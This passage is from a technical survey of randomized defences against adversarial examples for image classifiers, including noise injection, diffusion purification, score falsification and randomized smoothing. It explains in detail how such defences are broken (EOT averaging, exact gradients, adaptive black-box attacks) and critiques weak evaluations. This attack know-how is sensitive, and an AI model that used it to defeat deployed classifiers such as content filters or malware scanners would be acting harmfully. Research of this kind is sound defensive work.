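The clearest evidence that smoothing does something EOT cannot comes from the last two defences, k-winners-take-all and an anti-adversary layer, which are both deterministic. The anti-adversary layer alters each picture before the classifier receives it, and both defences make the loss jump as the input changes. EOT does not help against them because every run gives the same gradient, but smoothing lowered the accuracy of both by more than 17 points at 100 steps.

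Ten-step PGD overestimated the robustness of Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN mainly because it took too few steps. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps cut their accuracy to 20.5% and 13.9%, and smoothing removed only another 2.3 and 1.4 points.

### Is the surface rough, or were there too few samples?

For the noisy defences, smoothing and sample size are hard to separate. Eustratiadis and colleagues compared EOT and smoothing in ten-step attacks:

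| Attack | Gradients per step | PNI | Learn2Perturb | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| EOT only | 16 | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Smoothing only | 16 | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 256 | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

They conclude that smoothing and EOT serve different purposes and work best together. But the combined attack averages 256 gradients, sixteen times as many as either method alone. They also tried each method with up to 32 samples, and neither matched the combination, though 32 is far below 256. If the network draws fresh noise at each nearby point, smoothing averages over that noise too, which could explain why the two middle rows are so similar. An attack with 256 EOT samples at a single point would show how much of the gain comes from smoothing.

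Their theorem does not justify the choice of 16 samples either, so that choice rests on the experiments. The theorem bounds the difference between the average loss over m nearby points and the true smoothed loss, and the bound shrinks as m grows. But for a CIFAR-10 picture with m = 16, σ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the bound is larger than the greatest change in loss that the theorem's assumptions allow within the budget.

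### What the remaining accuracy means

WCA kept 37.6% accuracy, far below the 71.4% in the original paper but not zero. Part of the drop came before any smoothing, since the same network kept only 58.4% under ten steps with EOT. A likely reason is that Eustratiadis and colleagues used steps of 0.01, about a third of the attack budget, while the original test used steps of a tenth, and larger steps give the attack more room to correct an early mistake. They had also retrained every noisy network, so this copy of WCA may differ from the original.

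The network could score 37.6% even if every picture had an adversarial example, since a noisy network can be right in up to half of its runs on pictures that fool its noise-free version. More steps might also have lowered accuracy further, since going from 10 to 100 smoothed steps had lowered it by almost 16 points.

The smoothed attack, which used 16 random perturbations per step, left k-winners-take-all with 30.7% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had used 20,000 per step and reduced its accuracy almost to zero. The networks were not identical, but both tests used CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so almost all the accuracy left by the smoothed attack was probably an artefact. K-winners-take-all is the only one of these defences with a much stronger attack for comparison, but it would be unwise to treat WCA's 37.6% as more reliable.

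PNI's 13.7%, by contrast, is surprisingly low. PNI includes adversarial training, which by itself gave Madry and colleagues' network about 44%. In Popovic and colleagues' experiments, the noise lowered the default network's accuracy at 4/255 by only about six points relative to its twin, far less than the roughly 30-point gap between PNI and Madry's network. Rakin and colleagues had also found that PNI's accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps of PGD, whereas here it fell from 49.4% to 31.4% between 10 and 100 steps without any smoothing.

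The paper does not explain the low figure. It says only that its authors followed the original instructions where these were available, so accuracy may differ from the published results. They did not train the same model without noise, so it is unclear whether the noise had undermined adversarial training or the retraining had gone wrong. The architecture also made a large difference. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, PNI kept 9.4% accuracy with a ResNet-18 but 31.3% with a WideResNet-34-10, under the same 100-step smoothed attack.

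The ten-step PGD figures for PNI and Learn2Perturb, 49.4% and 56.1%, match those in earlier papers to the decimal, but the same defences scored 49.1% and 54.4% with EOT in the comparison of EOT and smoothing. The ten-step figures may come from the earlier papers, in which case the ten-step comparison mixes different networks. The 13.7% is good evidence that this copy of PNI was weak, but a poor estimate of how robust PNI is in general. Popovic and colleagues' comparison with a twin better tests whether the noise helps.

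Neither study shows that its attack is the strongest possible. A tester could still attack WCA through its noise-free network, or replace the classification loss with one that very large logits do not affect.

### Random weights and a reversed order of attacks

Developers continued to propose noise defences, now often with AutoAttack results. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) introduce constrained trainable random weights (CTRW), a method that multiplies each value entering the first convolution by a random weight. The network learns the mean and standard deviation of every weight, and it also gets adversarial training. Without a constraint, the standard deviations shrink towards zero, as in PNI, so training keeps their sum above a lower limit.

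Ma and colleagues derive the lower limit from the angle between gradients. Their aim is that the gradients from two draws of the noise should rarely point in similar directions, so that an adversarial example made with one draw fails with the next. This is an openly stated plan to produce what Athalye and colleagues call stochastic gradients. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

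| | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Random weights, no lower limit | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

Without random weights, accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger, but with CTRW it rises, and the one-step attack is the most effective of the three. This is the first of the five warning signs, and it appears in the developers' own results. A WideResNet-34 with CTRW scored 74.23% under AutoAttack, which would put it above the best network on RobustBench.

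Ma and colleagues' description of their test suggests a cause. The attacker draws the noise once and uses it for every PGD step, but the network draws new noise when it classifies the resulting image. Extra steps therefore only fit the perturbation more closely to noise that the network won't use for its prediction. This would also explain why accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 69% as the number of steps rose from just over 10 to 100.

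The paper does not mention EOT or state which version of AutoAttack produced the 73.56%. The version matters because the standard one assumes a fixed classifier and stops attacking an image after a single misclassification, even though a new draw of the noise may restore the correct label. AutoAttack has a separate version for random classifiers, which averages 20 gradients per step.

The same effect probably explains the result for DeepFool, which sets no limit on how much it changes the picture. DeepFool reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.35% but left CTRW's at 82.45%. It stops just past the boundary, so a small change in the network can make the attack fail. An attacker who averaged over many draws would push the picture farther. Until someone runs such an attack on CTRW, its robust accuracy is unknown, and the figures above are weak upper bounds.

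### Random changes to the input

Other defences apply the randomness to the picture instead of the network's features. One of them, BaRT, applies several random operations in a row, such as blurs, added noise and colour shifts. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested it on ImageNet at 4/255 in *DRIFT*. With a ViT-B/16 transformer as the classifier and five random operations, BaRT kept 31.22% accuracy under PGD when the attacker ignored the defence. When the attacker used EOT and replaced the gradient of the operations with a simple stand-in (BPDA), accuracy fell to 7.31% under PGD and 4.67% under AutoAttack. With a ResNet classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

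Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, DRIFT, places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. They argue that EOT works because the gradients through different random transformations are similar, so they train the filters to make these gradients differ, keep ordinary accuracy high, and resist attacks made on the classifier alone.

They report running AutoAttack in its "standard configuration", with 40 steps and five EOT samples per step. The ViT-B/16 kept 56.74% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 54.90% under AutoAttack with EOT. When they added BPDA, accuracy rose to 64.17% and 61.23% respectively. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with a worse one, and the lower accuracies, measured without BPDA, are the relevant ones.

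In an appendix, they raised the number of EOT samples. The last row here is a calculation of how often a random sample includes every filter:

| Gradients averaged per step | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy at 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| PGD accuracy at 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| Chance that all four filters appear | 23% | 78% | 99% |

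At a perturbation size of 4/255, attacking with five samples, as in the main results, overstates accuracy by at least 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at 20 samples. Because there are only four filters, an attacker can compute the exact average gradient instead of sampling, using one gradient through each filter. This takes less computation than five random draws.

When four filters were trained only for ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks on the classifier, the ViT-B/16 had 8.47% accuracy under PGD with EOT. Adding the losses that make gradients differ raised this to 56.74%, but hardly changed accuracy under an attack that ignored the filters. A five-sample average is less accurate when the gradients differ more, so at least part of the gain must come from making the attack's gradient estimate worse.

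Guesmi and Shafique looked for obfuscation and found none. They confirmed that computed gradients match the measured change in loss, and they plotted the loss surface, which was smooth. Both checks help detect broken or vanishing gradients, but they don't show whether the five samples used in the main attack are enough. For the plot, they averaged the loss over 128 draws, about 25 times as many.

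### Diffusion purification

The most ambitious random defences try to remove the attacker's change. Diffusion purification first adds random noise to the picture, which masks part of the change. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, then restores a clean picture in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure is the best-known version. Another, GDMP, uses the original input to guide the restoration.

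Computing the gradient through every restoration step of a purification defence takes a lot of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most developers of these defences regarded BPDA, which avoids computing this gradient, as the strongest adaptive attack. *DiffAttack* (Kang and Song, 2023) added a loss at intermediate restoration steps and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20% compared with earlier attacks.

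Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that a simpler correction was enough. They store the picture after each restoration step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This gives the exact gradient without keeping every step's intermediate values in memory. Others had tried this, but Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations. In some, rounding probably made the model run at slightly different time steps when the program computed the gradient than it had during restoration.

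They also changed how one counts a success. Earlier testers usually purified the final attacked picture once, which can miss errors that occur in only some runs. Kassis and colleagues therefore report two figures. For the first, the attack succeeds if any of ten runs is wrong at any attack step. For the second, the classifier takes a majority vote over ten runs. The table gives accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255, with ten EOT samples per step:

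| Defence | Gradient | No wrong run | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The first figure is a strict measure, because a long attack gives the classifier hundreds of chances to make one mistake. The majority vote better shows whether an attacked picture is reliably misclassified, and by that measure the exact gradient lowered DiffPure's accuracy by almost 33 points, to 39.45%. Like any accuracy measured under attack, this is an upper bound, but the underlying classifier had no adversarial training, so purification may well provide some protection at this budget.

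With exact gradients, DiffAttack's additional losses did not clearly help. They left DiffPure at the same 39.45%, and on ImageNet they did worse than plain AutoAttack. Much of the difficulty in attacking these defences had come from faulty gradients, which special attacks partly made up for.

The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack with a WideResNet-28-10. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again. Standard software does not do this by default, which left the original attack without a meaningful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues computed it and used 128 samples, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% when every run had to be correct.

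Kassis and colleagues then broke DiffPure's majority vote with a different kind of change, which alters neighbouring pixels together so that the added noise hides it less easily. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.73% or 3.13%, depending on the classifier, and GDMP's fell to at most 0.39%. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference rather than the largest change to any pixel value, so it shows that DiffPure fails against changes that are hard to notice, but not that nearly every picture has an adversarial example within 8/255.

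*TARO* (2026) confirms the result for two purification defences, which both fell to 0.0% under the same attack. It also reports that a new purification method is substantially more robust. The test of the new method covered 64 pictures in three trials and averaged 20 gradients per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 on the same data set.

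## Does unpredictability itself protect a classifier?

An attacker has to submit a picture before a noisy classifier draws its noise, so the picture must fool a version of the network that the attacker has never seen. Better gradient estimates don't obviously remove this advantage for the classifier.

### Attacking one draw and facing another

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, state this advantage as a precise condition. They study classifiers that average the outputs of several noisy runs for each prediction. The attacker uses one set of noise draws to compute a change δ to the picture, and the classifier uses another set to label the changed picture. Each set has its own decision boundary, so δ points towards a different boundary from the one that determines the label.

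For scores that are linear in the input, they prove exactly when the attack fails. Let s be the score of the true class minus the score of some wrong class, in the draws used for the prediction. Let α be the angle between δ and the direction in which s falls fastest. If α is 90 degrees or more, δ can't make that wrong class win. Otherwise that class fails to win exactly when

s(x) / (‖∇s‖₂ cos α) > ‖δ‖₂.

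When α is zero, the left-hand side is the ordinary distance to the boundary. If the score is 3 and the gradient has length 2, that distance is 1.5, but an attack 60 degrees away from the shortest direction has to travel 3.

An attack is therefore more likely to fail if the prediction margin s(x) is larger, the gradient is shorter or the angle is wider. A large margin and a short gradient also protect an ordinary network, so only the angle's effect is specific to noisy classifiers. Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the expected angle grows with the variance of the gradient and shrinks as the mean gradient gets longer, and a simulation with random vectors in 1,000 dimensions supported this. An attacker can reduce the angle by averaging more gradients. But Däubener and Fischer argue that the angle never reaches zero, because the classifier still draws fresh noise for its prediction, and that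 some of the advantage must therefore remain however many samples the attacker uses.

They also prove a sufficient condition for curved scores, which adds L‖δ‖₂/2 to the denominator, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. This condition is too strict to be useful. In the network they tested, L could be as high as 20, and two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the condition can't cover any change longer than about 0.32 unless the attack moves away from the boundary. The linear condition, however, predicted the measured accuracy well for small changes.

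### What the experiments measured

Däubener and Fischer trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, some with random weights and others with noise on the input. On CIFAR-10 they used two wide residual networks with dropout rates of 0.3 and 0.6. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero, and they left it on during prediction. Most attacks took a single gradient step under an L2 limit. Accuracy fell for every type of network as the attacker averaged more draws, from one up to 100 or 1,000, and it also fell under 100-step PGD.

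The table shows accuracy when the attacker averaged 100 draws, with an L2 budget of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns differ only in how many draws the classifier averaged for its own prediction.

| Network | Unaltered, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, less variable | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Random weights, more variable | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
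| Input noise, variance 0.05 | 88.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 92.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout 0.6 | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

In each pair, the network with more variable predictions kept more accuracy under attack. Däubener and Fischer attribute this mainly to wider angles, but the more variable networks also had shorter average gradients. With dropout at 0.6, the average gradient was 16% shorter than with dropout at 0.3. If the margins are equal, the shorter gradient alone puts the boundary 19% farther away, which would help a deterministic network just as much. The main experiments don't include a noise-free version of each network, which could separate the two explanations.

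The attack was also weak, because it took only a single gradient step. Paiton and colleagues found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 0.25 for about 98% of test pictures on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. If both groups scaled pixel values the same way, the 47.0% at a distance of 0.3 is probably due more to the single step than to the dropout.

### Does the advantage ever vanish?

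The last two columns of the table are evidence against a lasting advantage. A prediction that averages 100 draws has a tenth of the random variation of a prediction from one draw. If unpredictability at prediction time protected the classifier, averaging should have lowered its accuracy under attack. But accuracy changed by less than a point in five of the six networks and rose in the sixth.

Däubener and Fischer explain that averaging more draws narrows the angle α but also shortens the gradient, because the random parts cancel. The rate at which the score falls along δ, ‖∇s‖₂ cos α, stays the same on average. They use this to justify choosing any convenient number of draws for predictions, but it also undermines their claim about the attacker. If the attacker averages enough draws to learn the mean gradient exactly, the score falls on average just as fast as it would in a deterministic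 classifier that averages every possible draw.

The linear classifier with 3,072 weights shows this in numbers. Suppose again that the noise on each weight is ten times as large as the weight, and that the attacker knows the mean weights. Typical values are:

| Draws per prediction | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between attack and steepest direction | 84° | 45° | 6° |
| Gradient length, relative to the mean gradient | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
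| Average fall in score, relative to the deterministic classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An 84-degree misalignment does not weaken the attack on average, because the gradient is also ten times as long. With 10,000 draws, the classifier is effectively deterministic and its boundary hardly moves. Any remaining misalignment then comes from the attacker's own sampling, which the attacker can improve.

Symmetric noise protects a classifier only by chance. As with weight-covariance alignment, it can make an attack that is certain to succeed against the deterministic classifier fail some of the time, but the attack still succeeds with a probability of at least one half.

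Däubener and Fischer suggest that the remaining angle might explain why the accuracy of parametric noise injection (PNI) levelled off above that of its deterministic counterpart under PGD. Popovic and colleagues' tests suggest instead that the attack used too few samples, since PNI's accuracy fell below its deterministic counterpart's once the attack averaged 25 gradients per step.

### One attempt or many

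A gamble is a poor defence if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the classifier draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Cutting an attacker's chance of success from 100% to 50% is useful where a failed attempt can have consequences. A traveller rejected at a passport gate may have to face an officer, and a bank may lock an account after one failed identity check. But someone who uploads a banned picture to a website can usually try again after a rejection and needs only one acceptance. The same is true of people who send spam or try to get malicious files past a scanner.

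An attacker alters a road sign once, but a car's camera classifies it in many frames, each with a new draw of the random noise. If one wrong frame can trigger braking, the repeated draws help the attacker. If the software instead takes a vote over the frames, the result is close to that of a deterministic classifier.

A defender could also compute the noise from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. An attacker could then get a new draw of noise by changing one pixel by a single step.

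### Choosing at random among classifiers

In the theoretical version of the question, the defender has several fixed classifiers and picks one at random for each picture. The attacker knows the classifiers and the probability of each being picked, but not which one was picked. For each picture, the attacker looks for the permitted change with the highest chance of causing an error. Averaging that chance over the data gives the error under attack.

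Suppose that the input is one number, with an example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2.5, and that the attacker may move either by up to 1.5. Two classifiers place their boundaries at 0.5 and at 2:

| Classifier | Chance of fooling the example at 0 | Chance of fooling the example at 2.5 | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary at 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
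| One of the two, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of their scores, boundary at 1.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which averaging two classifiers' scores produces a classifier that is worse than either. It also proves that choosing a classifier at random can never be worse than using the worst one in the set, because not knowing which classifier was picked can't help the attacker. But random choice can still be worse than using the best one, so adding a weak classifier may do harm.

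Pinot and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat the defender and attacker as players in a game. They show that when both must choose deterministically, the game has no equilibrium, so at least one side can always do better by changing its choice. They also show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better. They build such a mixture by adding a second classifier chosen so that attacks on the first tend to fail on it, though they acknowledge that the second has adversarial examples of its own. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

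Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomise too. They prove that this game has no duality gap, so the lowest error the defender can guarantee equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist. The paper also gives algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that comes close to an equilibrium.

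Neither theorem shows that a particular mixture is robust, and PGD is a poor test of whether it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that when a defence chooses at random among linear classifiers, PGD may find no adversarial example even when one exists.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two linear classifiers have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a picture has a score of 0.8 on both, and the L2 budget is 1. If the attacker uses the whole budget against the first classifier, its score falls to −0.2, and a classifier chosen at random is wrong half the time. PGD on the average loss instead lowers both scores equally, to 0.09. The average cross-entropy is higher than in the first attack (0.65 compared with 0.58), but neither classifier is fooled, so maximising the average loss has not maximised the error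 rate.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC for random ensembles and proved that it avoids this failure for linear classifiers. They ran it on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures, from ResNet-20 to WideResNet-28-4. Under ARC, random ensembles were more vulnerable to L-infinity changes than single networks with standard adversarial training. The earlier gains for random ensembles therefore came at least partly from testing them with unsuitable attacks.

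### When a deterministic classifier does as well

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia et al., 2023) shows that, with two classes, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. To prove this, let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "class B" for input x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "class B" when h(x) > t.

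For a picture of class A, let H be the highest value of h that the attacker can reach. The random classifier is wrong with probability H. The deterministic classifier with threshold t is wrong if H > t, which is true for a fraction H of all thresholds. The same reasoning works for class B. The average error of the deterministic classifiers under attack, taken over all thresholds, therefore equals the random classifier's, so at least one of them does no worse.

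This argument assumes that the attacker cares only about the chance of an error. Pinot and colleagues also penalise the attacker for altering a picture. The attacker may then forgo a change that succeeds only half the time, even though it would make one that always succeeds, so a mixture of classifiers can give protection that no threshold can.

With three classes, randomness can help even without a penalty. Suppose the data consists of one picture from each class, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same in-between picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give each in-between picture one label, so it misclassifies one member of every pair. The attacker can therefore cause errors on at least two of the three originals, which makes the error under attack at least two-thirds. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels is wrong only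 half the time.

Here unpredictability protects the classifier, but only against a single attempt. With two attempts, the attacker fools the random classifier 75% of the time, while the best deterministic classifier is fooled 67% of the time, however many attempts the attacker makes.

The defender can also draw the random numbers once and reuse them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough fixed draws has an adversarial loss closely related to that of the random classifier. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. Where this result applies, most of the benefit comes from combining many versions of the classifier, and the classifier doesn't need to be unpredictable.

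### Attackers who see only scores

So far the attacker has known the network. Many classifiers instead run as online services, where an attacker submits pictures, sees the scores and may have to pay for each query. The Square attack works in this setting by trying random changes and keeping those that shrink the true class's lead over the others. A defender can try to mislead such an attack by falsifying the scores.

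Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add random noise to the classifier's scores whenever the highest confidence is below a threshold. Ordinary pictures rarely produce such low confidence, but an attack has to pass through this region to reach another class. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 30%, the success rates of four score-based attacks fell from 96.5–100% to 0–8%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The attacks ran with their original code and default settings, so they did not average out the noise.

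Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a new random number at each query, for example one between 0.5 and 1,000. Like any rescaling of the logits, this leaves every label unchanged. It cut the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 43% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

In a further test, the attacker submits each candidate picture several times and averages the answers, as in EOT. The table shows the share of pictures on which the Square attack succeeded. It includes two rival defences, one that adds noise to the network's internal features and one that adds noise to the input.

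| Queries averaged per candidate | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 71.6% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Input noise | 56.8% | 82.7% | 92.8% | 83.7% |

Averaging removed most of the protection in every row. The decline for feature and input noise at 100 queries probably occurred because the query limit left the attack too few steps. Averaging also increased the number of queries needed. Against random scaling with 50 queries per candidate, successful attacks took about 1,200 queries, compared with 115 on the undefended network. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness, but point out that they require more resources and are easier to detect.

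They also found that, without averaging, success hardly rose as the query limit grew from 1,000 to 10,000, and took this as a sign of "genuine robustness". The network can't be robust, because the Square attack had found an adversarial example for every picture it attacked on the undefended network, and all of those examples still work on the defended one. More likely, the attack gets stuck because one unusually small multiplier makes a candidate look much better than it is, and the attack then rejects real improvements.

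An attacker may not even need averaging. In Dashtbani and colleagues' set-up, the attacker sees the scaled logits and could minimise AutoAttack's logit ratio instead. A single query would give the same value for this ratio whatever the multiplier. The paper's only adaptive attack on random scaling was averaging.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) falsifies the scores without randomness. It divides the true logit margin into intervals of length 6 and each interval into narrow bands, which alternate between two lines that set the reported margin. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper line and rises on the lower one. For example, a true margin of 3 on the lower line is reported as 0.9. If the attacker finds a better candidate with a true margin of 2, the service reports either 1.2 or 3.2, depending on the line. Both look worse than 0.9, so the attack rejects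 the improvement.

Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the two lines at random and decided against it. Randomness would have made the defence easier to break, because an attacker could repeat the same query until both answers appeared, then minimise the higher one. Fu and colleagues give the expected number of queries as five when the lines are equally likely, but it is three, because the first query gives one answer and the other takes two more on average.

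They tested the Square attack with four rules for accepting candidates, on ImageNet pictures with a limit of 2,500 queries. These are the accuracies for a WideResNet-50:

| Acceptance rule | No defence | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% |

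Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% accuracy as the worst case. But simulated annealing, which accepts many worse candidates early on and fewer later, is too weak an attack to support a claim of robustness, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1%. This defence also leaves every label unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can be no higher than 1.6%. Their version alters only the top class's score, and they did not test an attack that follows the runner-up's score instead.

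The direction-reversing rule was more effective against AAA, an older deterministic defence that bends the reported loss into a wave. It reduced AAA's accuracy on the same network from 52.4% to 36.8%. With almost the same idea, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the attack's success against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%. Deterministic false scores are therefore also unsafe if the attacker can learn their pattern.

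*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that computes false probabilities whose gradient points away from the true gradient, while keeping the predicted label. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack's success on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 transformer, it fell from 97.9% to 33.8%.

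Javeri and colleagues' adaptive attacks on the transformer did worse than the plain attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of pictures. Averaging ten queries per candidate succeeded on 24.0%, and reversing direction succeeded on 30.1%. The defence is deterministic, so averaging wastes nine out of ten queries. The researchers report 30.1% as the result for an adaptive attacker, but such an attacker could have used the plain attack instead.

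The paper's measurements suggest that a better attack is possible. On CIFAR-10, the false gradient differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. For small random steps, the chance of misjudging whether a step helps is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15%. An attacker who judges about 85% of such steps correctly should still make progress, given enough queries and a rule that tolerates occasional mistakes.

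Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion also do nothing against an attacker who uses only the labels or transfers adversarial examples from another network. Label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, while score-based ones may need dozens. False scores can therefore delay attacks somewhat on a service that charges for queries or blocks suspicious accounts, but its classifier still has as many adversarial examples as before.

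## When does averaging over noise give a guarantee?

The accuracies measured for noisy classifiers in the previous sections are upper bounds. Noise can also give a lower bound if the defender adds it to the picture itself and takes a vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker must change a picture to overturn such a vote.

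### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. Imagine adding independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The label g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return for such a noisy copy of x. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates them:

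1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and notes the most common class, A.
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how often the answer is A.
3. From this count, it computes a lower limit p_A on the true probability of A, using a method that gives too high a limit at most once in a thousand times.
4. If p_A is above one half, it returns A together with a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

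If p_B is an upper limit on the probability of every other class, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. No change with an L2 length below R can alter the label g(x). In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, let σ be 0.5 and the two probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

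### Why the vote cannot change quickly

When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. Suppose we know only that f classifies 90% of the original cloud as A. The worst f consistent with this makes its errors where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which is farthest in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with errors everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

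In the example, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture. If the attacker moves the picture 0.5 towards it, A still gets 61% of the votes. A loses its majority only when the picture reaches the boundary. In general, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, however erratic f is.

The radius can't be improved without knowing more about f. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any longer change, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities for which the vote would go to a different class.

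For a linear base classifier, the radius equals the exact distance to the boundary. With the earlier classifier, which has 3,072 weights of ±0.05, the picture with a score of 3 is 1.08 from the boundary in L2. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 1.39, so the classifier mislabels 1.5% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.985) = 1.08. Random changes of 8/255 would never have produced an error on this picture, but noise sixteen times as large does, and the distance to the boundary can be calculated from the share of errors.

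Smoothing doesn't move the boundary of a linear classifier, so it only certifies a margin the classifier already had. Smoothing a neural network also makes it more robust. The smoothed networks' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design under the DeepFool attack.

### Why nothing has to be hidden

The proof covers every change within the radius, regardless of how the attacker found it. The attacker may know the network's weights and the value of σ, and may average as many gradients as they like. The smoothed classifier g is a fixed function of the picture, and the random draws only estimate its output. (The program should draw its noise after receiving the picture, since an attacker who knew the draws could fit the picture to them. This protects the estimate, but the radius is a property of g.)

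The theorem also allows f to be random. Random self-ensemble, for instance, adds noise to the input and inside the network. If it took a majority vote, the input noise would give it a certificate. The internal noise could affect that certificate only by changing the vote shares.

Noise added only at a later layer guarantees robustness to changes in the features, but not to changes in the input. Suppose a network adds noise with σ = 0.5 to its features and 90% of the runs agree. By the same theorem, no change to the features shorter than 0.64 can overturn the vote. But an attacker changes pixels, and if the layers before the noise can stretch distances by a factor of 40, a pixel change of length 0.016 may be enough. No useful upper limit on this factor is known for ordinary networks. The arguments for feature separation and the bound for weight-covariance alignment have the same gap.

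### Feature-level stochastic smoothing

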